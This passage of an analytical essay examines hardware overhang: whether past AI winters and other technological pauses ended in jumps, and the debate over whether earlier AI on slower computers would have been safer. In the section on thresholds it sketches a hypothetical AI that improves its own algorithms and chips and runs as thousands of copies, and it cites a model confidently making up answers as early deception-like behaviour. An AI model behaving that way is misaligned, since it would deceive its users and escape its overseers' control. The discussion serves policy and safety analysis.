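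The speeds EXO Labs measured allow a rough check. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as producing one, so the Pentium II could train the smallest model on about 13 tokens a second. At that rate, one pass through a training text of 100 million tokens would take about three months.

| Adjustable values | Tokens produced per second | Time to train on 100 million tokens |
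|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39 | 3 months |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 9 years |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 | 1,000 years |

rahen is right about the smallest model, at least for a single training run. A laboratory with fifty such computers could have made a hundred attempts in six months. A supercomputer could have trained the 15-million model, but not the largest, because Meta trained that one on trillions of tokens. A single trillion would take the Pentium II about ten million years.

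The training text is a further obstacle, even for the small models. They learned from very simple children's stories that OpenAI's much larger models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for the purpose. A laboratory in 1998 would have had to pay people to write the stories.

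## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Five of the six cases below are pauses in a line of AI research. Chess, where work never stopped, is the comparison.

| Case | What stopped, and why | Kind of pause | Did usable compute rise? | Did training data grow? | Later gain | Does stored compute explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 to about 1991 | US government funding, after a critical review | External, though progress had slowed | Yes, thousands of times | Yes, from the 1980s | Level with older programs in about five years, no jump past them | Partly: the new method also needed electronic text and ideas from speech recognition |
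| Speech recognition, 1970s | Bell Labs' research and an ARPA program, by funders' decisions | External and partial | Yes | Yes, slowly | Steady until 2009 | No: IBM used faster machines as they came |
| Neural networks, 1969 to 1986 | Most research, because nobody could train several layers | Internal | Only a little | Hardly, and the first results needed little | From toy problems to zip codes in about three years | Hardly: backpropagation does |
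| Neural networks, 1990s to 2012 | Most research, because deep networks trained badly | Mostly internal | Yes, thousands of times | Yes, hundreds of times | 3 to 13 years above trend on images | Largely, together with data and technique |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | Sales and funding, after products disappointed | Mostly internal | Yes, thousands of times | No: people wrote the rules | None that anyone measured | There was no gain to explain |
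| Chess | Nothing | None | Yes, 38 percent a year | Not needed for most of the period | About 55 rating points a year | No large stock built up |

Computers on the market got much cheaper in every case, so falling prices can't explain why only one pause ended in a large gain from the compute that had become available during it. In 2012 researchers had a method that improves with more calculation, over a million labeled examples, and cheap chips that suited the method. Researchers working on expert systems had only the chips, while those working on neural networks in 1986 had the method but few examples and slow machines.

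Translation comes closest to the 2012 case, and data had grown there too. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) report extracting about three million pairs of matching sentences from the Canadian parliament's records, but they used only 117,000 in their first translation experiment, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. Of 73 test sentences, 48 percent were reasonable translations and 5 percent matched the official version exactly. The team began with only about 4 percent of its sentence pairs, which helps explain why translation improved over years rather than all at once.

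The record counts slightly against the fear that a policy pause in particular would lead to a jump. Machine translation is the clearest case of an external pause, and its revival produced no jump past the programs that others had kept working on. The largest gain followed a pause that was mostly internal. This evidence is weak because there is only one case of each kind.

The size of the 2012 jump is not unusual either. AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten or more years' progress in 20 of its 38 technological trends. Even allowing for how it chose those trends, a jump of three to thirteen years can easily happen without a pause before it.

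No leap was found for expert systems, but the field had no shared test comparable to a word error rate or the ImageNet contest. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes how rule processing became a feature of Oracle's database and other ordinary business software. Senator adds that expert systems often handled a small part of a professional's job, such as diagnosis for a doctor, so even a much better program would hardly have changed overall productivity. Some improvement may have gone unrecorded, though a leap like the one in image recognition would have been hard to miss.

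### Several hundred graphs and one near match

Six cases from one field are very few, so it helps to know how other technologies behave after a pause. Jeffrey Heninger's survey for AI Impacts drew on two collections that together contain several hundred graphs. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, which mostly record a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The other collection is AI Impacts' own set of 21 case studies of possible discontinuities.

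Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth back to the trend. Where that pattern appeared, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause, and whether a better input, such as computing hardware for AI or the engine for a vehicle, had driven the burst. Heninger also considered products that a government had banned and later allowed again.

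The nearest match was the land speed record. It did not rise significantly between 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and 1963. Engines kept improving during those years. Engineers developed jets for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast over the next two years. It then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend.

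AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the pace at 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the burst and 164 during it, about ninety times as fast. The burst looks much smaller when measured as a discontinuity. Two early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead of trend lines fitted separately to different periods, but no car was more than ten years ahead of a single line fitted to the whole record. The formula captures little of a change of pace, as with the hypothetical speech recognizer that returned exactly to its old trend.

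A change in the rules also helped end the pause. The jet car of September 1963 reached 407 miles per hour, but the governing body did not at first count the run, because the car had only three wheels and its engine didn't drive them. In December 1964 officials agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels.

The timing resembles that of the graphics cards behind AlexNet. Jets had been on the market for only about five years when one broke the record, much less time than the pause had lasted. Heninger adds that even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If land speed had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and the record would have risen more smoothly.

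Pauses in technological progress are common. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Heninger identified 18 plateaus in 11 series of measurements, judging by eye. They lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21, so the AI winters were of ordinary length. Six of the plateaus (in tractors, steam power plants, bridges, crewed altitude records, artificial light and land speed) began between 1935 and 1943 and lasted past the end of the Second World War.

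Those six plateaus are the best natural tests in the collection, if the war caused them. It probably didn't cause all of them, since tractors were still no more fuel-efficient in 1970 and the plateau in bridge spans lasted until about 1982. After its plateau, artificial light became ten orders of magnitude brighter in the 16 years to 1976, but that increase came from the laser, a new method, and not from a stockpile of an older input.

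This matters for how much weight the survey can bear. "No good example in several hundred graphs" sounds like a very low rate, but most of the graphs contain no external pause and so don't test the argument at all. If $n$ real tests produced no overhang, the highest true rate that would still give this result one time in twenty is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That figure is 1 percent for 300 tests and 39 percent for six. Heninger's survey makes it hard to believe that an overhang follows almost every external pause, but one could still follow many of them.

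### Staircases that look like pauses

The graph for optical fiber comes closest to the predicted shape. It shows the amount of data a cable carries multiplied by the distance the data travels. This product rose steadily from 1975, stopped rising in 1985, and about five years later jumped back to its old trend.

Progress in optical fiber stalled for reasons within the technology. Each generation of fiber improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as engineers reach the limits of the design, and the next generation starts the process again. Plotted in sequence, these S-shaped curves form a staircase. Most new generations needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. The record energies of particle accelerators followed a similar pattern, growing slowly from 1960 to 1980, as existing designs gave diminishing returns,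 and then faster with new designs.

Heninger excludes both because a law that halts research would not produce this pattern. The fiber case deserves some weight in assessing Shulman and Sandberg's argument, which is about software that is hard to write. A technology that needs several missing parts can advance abruptly when the last one arrives, even if nobody has stockpiled anything. AlexNet also needed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of its gain came from stored hardware and how much from the arrival of the last missing part.

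Prohibition is the only ban and repeal that Heninger examined in detail. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry in general improved and other countries kept brewing and distilling. If an overhang had built up, alcohol should have become much cheaper after repeal. Heninger found no usable figures on production costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price, but consumption also depends on income and habit, and repeal came during the Depression. The case therefore provides almost no evidence either way.

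### Why a burst might be rare

Heninger offers several explanations, and calls them speculative. One is that temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and now has the status quo on its side, while the banned industry has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually stay. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, strict guidelines replaced the halt. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

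In the notes to the survey for AI Impacts, Heninger cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that American voters narrowly approved in state referendums. About 40 percent were still in force a century later, which Heninger takes as evidence that policies persist. But about 60 percent had disappeared, mostly within a few decades. These figures make it plausible that a ban would last twenty years and then end, which is the worst case for an overhang.

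The reasoning also doesn't show what happens when a ban does end. If bans seldom end, that explains why nobody can find examples of a burst after one. This can reassure someone who expects a permanent ban, but not someone planning a five-year pause.

Another explanation is that a ban drives away money and people. New technologies depend on the promise of future profit, so a ban leads investors to look elsewhere. Students choose other careers and experienced staff leave. Heninger thinks that capital might return soon after a ban ends but that talent would take longer.

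The AI cases support the first half of this better than the second. Money and people did leave, but they came back quickly after a striking result. Neural network conferences filled up within two years of the 1986 backpropagation paper, and large companies were rushing to hire researchers within months of AlexNet. These results brought them back by showing that the method worked. The end of a ban wouldn't show that, so recovery could be slower. But if the field was doing well before the ban, investors would hardly need a new demonstration.

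Heninger's remaining explanation is that a pause can slow hardware progress by taking away customers, whereas the overhang argument assumes that hardware improves as fast as it would have without a pause. The size of this effect depends on how much of the hardware market the paused technology accounts for. Record cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, so jet engines improved without them. AI was also a small part of the computer market during its winters, when businesses and video gamers paid for better computers. The winters therefore come from a period when losing AI customers did not slow hardware enough to limit an overhang. AI's share of the chip market is now much larger.

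### Warships, reactors and the special case of compute

Readers of the survey disputed its conclusion, and one wondered why the summary answer was a flat "No" when land speed looked so much like an overhang. That complaint is fair, and "one partial match" would be a more accurate answer.

The most detailed counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Naval Gazing (2018) judges that the treaty stopped an arms race and cut spending despite Japanese cheating. Arms Control Wonk (2012) argues that the treaty only moved the competition to heavy cruisers and submarines, which it left unrestricted, and calls the ten-year holiday from building battleships a fiction.

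A reader in the forum discussion of AI Impacts' survey argued that the American fleet grew explosively after the limits ended. Its tonnage rose from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, nearly sixfold. The reader put the growth in aircraft carriers at more than eightfold, counting each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one.

Heninger then examined tonnage figures for many countries from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. Heninger stopped trusting the figures after consulting Naval Gazing's author. The figures mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

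Better figures wouldn't settle the matter, because a navy's size mostly reflects how much a government spends on it. Another commenter noted that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. Most of this growth was new spending, judging by what the old budget would buy at the new prices. The aircraft are the part of the example that resembles an overhang. Engines and airframes improved through the 1920s and 1930s while navies built few ships to carry them, so each carrier launched in 1943 was worth far more than one launched in 1925, though nobody in the discussion measured the difference.

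Nuclear power is an example of what people expect from lifting restrictions. American reactors got steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten. Heninger points out that none of them expects a factor of a million, which is what extending the old trend to the present would give.

That shows people don't normally reason about overhangs this way, and it is a useful check on naive extrapolation, but it isn't evidence about what would happen. The old trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and a reactor can't cost less than its materials. One reader thought reactors did have an overhang, because there are better designs that nobody has built. That reader expected growth to be slow at first, because the trained workers and suppliers have gone, and faster once the industry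 had rebuilt itself. This middle position is plausible for AI as well, since a stock of unused improvements can be real and still take years to use up.

The most important objection is that compute is unlike other inputs. A reader of AI Impacts' blog argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a better input doesn't help much when work resumes. Progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI.

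The evidence partly supports this reader. In the land speed case, the engine was the bottleneck, and the record rose sharply when a better one became available. Large neural networks had too little compute before 2012 and improved a lot when they got more. Among cases where the stored input was the bottleneck, a burst looks fairly normal. Heninger's hundreds of graphs mostly cover technologies with no such dominant input, so they may be the wrong reference class.

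Whether compute is the bottleneck varies within AI, as the table shows. It was the bottleneck for image recognition in 2000, but never for expert systems, nor for the neural networks of 1970, which lacked a training method. The claim that compute is the bottleneck is therefore about a particular method at a particular time, and one has to check it for that method before predicting a jump.

### How the winters mislead

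Stored compute explains much of the later gain in one of the five pauses. If the five cases were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases aren't independent. One group at IBM connects speech recognition with translation, and neural networks appear twice.

People also chose these cases with hindsight. Neural networks get so much attention because they came back and succeeded. According to Senator, case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by finding and adapting similar past cases, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990. Language models dominate that conference now, and nobody looks for an overhang behind case-based reasoning because it had no later success to explain. Artificial life, a project to simulate evolving organisms, also attracted great interest in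 the early 1990s and then faded as a field, according to Communications of the ACM.

This selection makes overhangs look more common than they are. Adding five forgotten methods with no later jump would halve the rate, from one in five to one in ten. The choice of dates is also questionable. Insiders have organized their histories of AI around government funding, as Communications of the ACM notes. But mentions of artificial intelligence in printed books stopped growing in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age, and grew through the 1970s.

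Cause and effect are harder to separate. Funders often withdrew because progress had already slowed. Hutchins writes in a later history that the American sponsors of machine translation set up ALPAC because by 1964 they were increasingly worried by the lack of progress. His account of ALPAC's report says that two committee members were former translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought ALPAC's verdict was not strictly justified but called the funding cut "timely", because existing programs had largely exhausted what was then possible.

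A slowdown before the cut inflates any later jump measured in years. The formula for a discontinuity can be rewritten as

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

which is the total gain, converted into years at the old rate, minus the years that actually passed. Take again the speech recognizer that went from 40 to 90 points in twelve years. If the old rate was 2 points a year, it was 13 years ahead of trend. If progress had slowed to 1 point a year just before the funding stopped, the same score puts it 38 years ahead. Halving the old rate nearly triples the jump. The estimates for AlexNet are so far apart for much the same reason.

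For a ban on a field that is doing well, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Researchers who stopped because they were stuck had no method ready to use cheaper computers and had to wait for a new one. If a law stopped researchers in the middle of rapid progress, they would have a working method on the day it expired. The expert systems slump and the neural network pause of 1969 provide almost no evidence about that situation. This is the most serious weakness of the winters as a test of a policy pause, and more cases of the same kind would not correct it.

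No AI winter stopped work everywhere. Machine translation continued in Canada, France and Germany, as Khlyustova also notes, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the University of Texas project in 1978. Some research continued under another name. A standard AI textbook of 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences, according to Communications of the ACM, but engineers continued to work on pattern recognition in their own departments. In 2010, when the Lugano group set its record for reading handwritten digits, printed references to artificial intelligence had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling. In 2011, the organizer of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning researchers to help choose its papers, but few were interested.

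Some research continued through the AI winters and used new hardware as it arrived, so a worldwide halt would leave more unused compute than the winters did. Even a small group that keeps working can make a large difference. If a tenth of researchers carried on, and the pace of progress varied with the square root of their number, the field would move at about a third of its old speed. In a twenty-year pause, it would make progress that would once have taken more than six years.

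The same leakage makes the return look quicker than it would be after a complete halt, because returning researchers can borrow from others' work. IBM's translation team caught up quickly partly because it borrowed methods from speech recognition. After a halt that covered both fields, the team would have had the same cheap workstations but known much less about which methods to run on them.

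## Whether AI built earlier, on slower computers, would have been safer

When researchers returned to large neural networks around 2012, they had about a thousand times as much compute available as the old trend implied. Without the long slump, they would probably have built such networks sooner, on slower machines, and used the extra compute gradually. Some people who worry about dangerous AI think this would have been safer, while others think the world would have lost years of preparation for little gain.

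### GPT-3 ten years early

Paul Christiano argued that the world would probably be better off if someone had built the language model GPT-3 in 2010, a decade before OpenAI announced it. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, which argues that people who fear advanced AI should not speed it up in the hope of sparing the world a later shock. With that earlier start, Christiano thought, AI might have reached its early 2023 level in 2018. Further progress would have been slower, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and would already be paying for bigger training runs. The public would have had longer to respond, and safety researchers would have done more good work.

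His dates imply that a head start shrinks. In his alternative history, AI reaches the level of GPT-3 ten years early but the level of early 2023 only five years early, because the progress between them takes eight years instead of the less than three it actually took. The world therefore gets systems like GPT-3 ten years sooner, and has about five more years with them before AI reaches the later level.

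Christiano also put the trade in general terms. If someone's work makes AI a year more advanced now, he finds it plausible that overall timelines shorten by only half a year, because investment, hardware, the training of new researchers and product development all take time of their own. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a fraction $f$ of the lost time comes back, and a later year is worth $v$ times as much as a present one, the net gain for each lost year is

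$$fv - 1$$

With $f = 1/2$, the trade breaks even at $v = 2$. If only a quarter of the time comes back, later years have to be worth four times as much as earlier ones to break even.

Christiano thinks later years are worth more because more people work on safety as the danger gets closer, and their research becomes more useful. He rates most of the safety community's work as no more than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. By that estimate, having GPT-3 in 2010 would have been well worth it. By 2023 it was already fairly late, so later years could no longer be worth so much more than the present, and he thought faster progress had probably turned from good to harmful around GPT-3. He also thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind, if really good safety work turned out to begin only with more capable systems. Conjecture put the turning point earlier, at about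 GPT-2 (2019). Both therefore thought faster progress was harmful in 2023, but they disagreed about how harmful.

### Short timelines and slow takeoff

According to a participant in another forum discussion, fear of a hardware overhang was a fairly common motive at OpenAI in its early days. Looking back, this person thought the effect was real, and that having AI arrive while it was still expensive to scale up was more valuable than all the direct safety research that slower progress in those years would have allowed. But they thought the drawbacks of hurrying, including less time for the safety community to grow, outweighed this benefit.

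Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He sorted possible futures by whether human-level AI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought "soon and slow" was the safest combination. He argued that takeoff would probably be slower if AI came soon, because there would be less of a compute overhang, and that a slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. He also thought coordination would be easier if AI came soon. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz set out the case in more detail in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They wrote that the world is likely to take this path whether or not it is the safest, because a leading laboratory believes in it.

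One reader of Altman's essay was puzzled by the claim about compute, because in 2023 developers could still increase their spending enormously. If human-level AI came within a few years, it would come well before they had reached their limits, which would mean a large training overhang. Altman's argument makes sense for a run-time overhang, which would be smaller if AI arrived early, since ten more years of cheaper chips might let a small project run the same AI on a small cluster.

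The same discussion showed that "late" can mean two things. AI can arrive ten years later because the work takes ten more years, or because everyone stops for ten years and then builds it almost at once. The overhang argument applies much better to the pause. If work continues and AI still takes decades, the remaining steps were probably hard, and the steps beyond human level may be hard too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts the opposite of what Altman does for a late arrival. If AI research is fully automated only by the end of 2045, takeoff will probably be slower than if that happens sooner, and AI will probably have been part of the economy for a long time by then.

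The argument also depends on what happens to hardware. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) that Altman was trying to raise money to vastly expand chip manufacturing. Someone who fears a stock of powerful chips should not want more of them made sooner. Lovely later added that in 2025 OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals.

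Altman's defenders answered that chips are dangerous when they pile up unused, whereas new AI chips go straight into service and let developers see what each larger system does. One of them imagined a world that neglects AI for twenty years while the cost of compute halves every two or three years. Compute that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and someone could buy it all at once. This scenario does describe an overhang, but it shows only that neglecting AI while hardware improves is dangerous, not that hardware should improve faster. One critic argued that if all of humanity hibernated for twenty years and then resumed work, takeoff would be exactly as fast as before. Its speed depends on how far software lags behind hardware rather than on delay itself, so anyone who wants a slow takeoff should speed up everything except the bottleneck, which most people in this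 debate take to be chips.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable, because it makes machine intelligence arrive sooner, enlarges the overhang and lets developers succeed by brute force with methods they understand less well. He accepts that an overhang is dangerous but still prefers machine intelligence to arrive later. He would like hardware to improve more slowly, though he doubts anyone has much influence over its pace.

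### Could anyone have trained GPT-3 in 2010?

Checking whether the computers of 2010 were good enough makes Christiano's alternative history easier to judge. Training GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. GPT-2 probably took around $1.5 \times 10^{21}$, though OpenAI did not publish a figure. In November 2010 the fastest supercomputer was China's Tianhe-1A, which did $2.57 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on the standard speed test. Dividing the training compute by this speed gives the shortest plausible training time.

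| Fastest supercomputer | Operations per second | Time to train GPT-2 | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | $2.57 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 days | 3.9 years |
| Titan, November 2012 | $1.76 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 day | 7 months |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | $3.39 \times 10^{16}$ | 12 hours | 3.5 months |

Real training programs rarely reach the speed of the standard test. At a third of that speed, GPT-2 would have taken three weeks on Tianhe-1A and GPT-3 nearly twelve years. But the test uses more precise arithmetic than neural networks need, and using less precision might have doubled the speed. With either correction, someone could have trained GPT-2 in 2010, but GPT-3 would have occupied the world's best computer for years. By 2013, a government willing to lend out its fastest machine could have had GPT-3 within a year.

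Training GPT-2 didn't require a supercomputer. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet each did about $5 \times 10^{11}$ useful operations a second during training. A thousand such cards, at around $500 each, could have trained GPT-2 in five weeks, if anyone had known how to make that many work together. The same thousand cards would have needed twenty years to train GPT-3.

So Christiano's example is a few years too early if taken literally, but roughly right if it means a clearly related but weaker system. More efficient methods could also make the date earlier. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would have cut GPT-3's training time on Tianhe-1A to about five months, but researchers would have had to find it using the computers of the 2000s. The same difficulty limits the experiments with Stockfish on old processors.

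There was already enough text in 2010. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and in 2006 Google had published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. But the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, dates from 2017, and in 2010 few people had any reason to think that a bigger language model would be worth the money. In a recollection reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy says that in about 2011 AI seemed to need better ideas above all. He was not sure then what he would have done with a computer ten times as big, though after GPT-3 he knew exactly how he would use one.

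That recollection describes what researchers believed, which is different from what was holding them back. A year later, AlexNet benefited from using far more compute than usual. But the belief mattered, because a laboratory director who shared it in 2010 would not have asked for four years on Tianhe-1A, or for the money to build a better machine.

### How much of a head start survives

Christiano's trade works only if some of the lost time is regained later, and that is an empirical question. One way to estimate how much is regained may be to look at the cost of compute.

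Outside estimates put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million in 2020. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same run would have cost $160 million in 2010. Suppose developers next want a model that takes a thousand times as much compute, and nobody will pay more than $1.6 billion for a training run. The bigger run would have cost $160 billion in 2010 and $5 billion in 2020. If nothing changes except hardware prices, it becomes affordable in 2023 whether GPT-3 was trained in 2010 or 2020. Training GPT-3 in 2010 would therefore have given people thirteen years to study such systems before the bigger run became affordable, instead of three.

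Next, suppose that once people work on these models, better methods also halve the compute needed every two years. The cost then halves every year, and the bigger run becomes affordable in 2016 in the early history and 2021 in the late one. The head start has shrunk from ten years to five. More generally, if hardware supplies $h$ halvings of cost a year and better methods supply $s$, the fraction of the head start that comes back is

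$$f = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

In this model, the fraction is hardware's share of progress. Christiano's one half means that hardware accounts for half of progress, which is also Grace's rough estimate for chess. If hardware's share is 23 to 33 percent, as in the comparison of Stockfish versions, later years would have to be worth three to four times as much as present ones for the trade to break even.

In the extreme case, hardware does not limit AI progress at all, and none of the time lost by speeding up research is regained later. A commenter under a post by the AI strategy researcher Kaj Sotala, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), took nearly this view. In the commenter's opinion, existing chips were already good enough for human-level AI, and the only large obstacle was research on methods. Speeding up that research would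 be like sending every safety researcher into hibernation for a few years, because they would face the same problem with less safety work done.

Conjecture drew AI progress as an exponential curve and argued that a small push early on brings the first lethal system forward by much more than the push itself. A commenter who had worked on safety at DeepMind objected that exponential growth doesn't have this property. If the growth rate is $dC/dt = kC$, a push that moves AI to where it would have been in a year brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year. The same is true of any curve whose slope depends only on its height, because the push just skips a year of growth. Compounding therefore neither adds to the harm nor reduces it. For the harm to shrink, as Christiano argues it does, progress must also depend on something that changes on its own schedule, as hardware prices do.

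In the same debate, a researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on the question that compared two simplified models of progress. In one, the underlying trend depends only on time, so a single large advance reveals little about what comes later. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times and add up, so a large advance means all later levels are reached sooner. The researcher reported that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. That would count against Christiano's argument, which requires progress to slow after an early gain.

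The wording of the result is unclear, however. The preceding sentence reports no evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one, which is not a finding of independence and, if anything, suggests that the two are related. The data were also limited and mostly exponential, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics. The researcher's best guess was a third picture, in which each advance uses up part of a limited stock, and that picture favors Christiano.

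Past bursts of progress are also mixed evidence. The land speed record stalled after the jet cars, as we would expect if those cars had used up gains that were due anyway, but ImageNet error rates kept falling fast after AlexNet.

### Money, and other kinds of AI

The calculation above holds the largest budget fixed, but a striking early success might raise it, as AlexNet's did. If costs halve every year, a tenfold increase in the budget brings a run forward by 3.3 years. If GPT-3 in 2010 had led companies to spend ten times as much on the bigger run as they otherwise would have at that stage, that run would have come more than eight years early. Less than two of the ten lost years would have been regained, so each later year would have to be worth about six times as much as a lost one to break even.

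The reply is that growth in spending is also limited. A company that raises its budget tenfold in 2015 can't make the same increase again in 2020, so some of the speed gained from early investment is offset by slower progress later. Because investment takes time to grow, Christiano counts its growth among the processes that win back some of the lost time. This works only if spending approaches a ceiling before AI becomes dangerous. If spending keeps growing until then, an early boom just makes everything happen sooner.

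One commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggested that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly use it up eventually, and if doing so early doesn't attract money or ideas that would otherwise have come later. As an ideal case, the commenter imagined that AI is certain to arrive in $X$ years and that pressing a button makes half of the remaining research happen at once, then stops all research for $X/2$ years before it resumes at its usual pace. AI still arrives in $X$ years, but people get $X/2$ years to study a much more advanced system. Real early progress doesn't come with a guaranteed stop. The DeepMind commenter replied that nobody in the debate thinks faster progress is good in every way, and that one has to weigh the smaller overhang against the lost time instead of requiring certainty.

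Conjecture also objected to the alternative history because it thought today's kind of AI was never inevitable. In its view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling and set the direction of the field. Without them, researchers might have stayed with symbolic methods or divided problems into parts for many small networks, and Conjecture considered both approaches safer than one large general model. (It thought an AI trained purely by trial and error, without language, would have been more dangerous.) On this view, GPT-3 in 2010 would have taken away ten years in which the field could have chosen a better path.

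The history of the AI winters partly supports the idea that AI could have taken a different path, since the timing of neural networks' return depended on luck, such as the arrival of programmable graphics cards. But the return itself looks less accidental than its timing, because methods that learn from data gained more from cheap compute than their rivals did. A safer path would have lasted only if its methods had kept up with large networks as computers got cheaper, and no method in the record did.

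### Thresholds and spare machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, reject outright the case for starting early. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues against the idea that gradual change must follow an AI that needs most of the world's computers.

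They expect intelligence to have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was smooth from generation to generation but very fast by the standards of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt. An AI that occupies a large fraction of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand fast copies might soon follow. They point out that a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If the data center draws 100 megawatts and the person 100 watts, the data center uses a million times as much power.

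That gap indicates how much efficiency might improve, but not how quickly. At Stockfish's rate of improvement, a thousandfold gain takes sixteen years. An AI that does its own research would presumably be faster, although if it occupies most of the world's computers, it has to share them with its experiments. We can't learn from the AI winters how much this would slow it down, because no program of those years improved itself.

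Even if there is a threshold, it doesn't favor a late start, because an AI that crosses it early, on slow machines, has fewer computers to spread to than the same AI would twenty years later. Thresholds make an early arrival less safe than Shulman and Sandberg hoped, but they may make a late one even more dangerous. The main drawback of an early arrival is that it leaves less time to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the many copies that training hardware can run once training ends. Slower machines can run fewer copies, but still many. GPT-3 needs about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations to produce a token. At full speed, Tianhe-1A, a 2010 machine, could have produced about 7,300 tokens a second, enough for roughly 1,500 copies writing five tokens a second each. A computer fast enough to train GPT-3 in a month could run about 70,000. Building the same model on Tianhe-1A would have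 cut the number of copies almost fiftyfold, but training would have taken nearly four years. Even 1,500 copies is far more than the single struggling system Sandberg pictures.

A commenter on Sotala's post described a simpler version of that scenario, in which human-level AI was possible in 1999 or 2009, but only on a specialized supercomputer of which the world had one or two, and gained little from spreading to ordinary machines. That seems better than the same AI in 2029, when it could run on dozens or even billions of machines. A reply agreed, provided that people would have needed years or decades to build more such computers or adapt the program to common ones, which would have given them time for fairly safe experiments. If they needed only months, the disaster would just have come in 2000 or 2010. The record suggests years, at least for work done by people. Ordinary personal computers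 took about nine years after Deep Blue's victory to reach Kasparov's level.

### What a year with the right systems is worth

Even if everyone agreed on how much time comes back, they would still disagree about what people can do with it, especially whether alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) can get far before anyone has seen the kind of system it is for.

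Sotala thought useful safety research couldn't be done before the relevant kind of AI existed. He had given up research on AI strategy because too much depended on what advanced AI would turn out to be like. His example of useful later work is Redwood Research, a laboratory whose experiments on language models would have been impossible before such models existed. If neural networks had taken off later and then developed faster, a similar laboratory would have had less time. He also noted that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, made up confident answers to questions on which it had no information. This gave researchers an early and fairly harmless example of something like deception, and commercial developers had their own reasons to fix it.

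A commenter turned the disagreement into numbers. Would we prefer ten more years to work on the problem, of which only the last two reveal the kind of AI that matters, or six years that all do? If a year with the relevant systems is worth $w$ ordinary years, the two options tie when

$$8 + 2w = 6w$$

which gives $w = 2$. This is the same break-even point as in Christiano's example, because the bargain is the same: the world gives up eight ordinary years for four additional relevant ones, or two for one. At his factor of ten, the short option is worth 60 ordinary years and the long one 28. If the short option lasts only three years, $w$ has to be 8 for a tie.

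Adding up years in this way assumes that one kind of year can replace another. Soares disputed this with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them by working in parallel. The other 100 are four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 shareable years get done in exchange, because the remaining 24 years are too few to finish the four projects. Neither the six years nor the ten years in the commenter's example would be enough.

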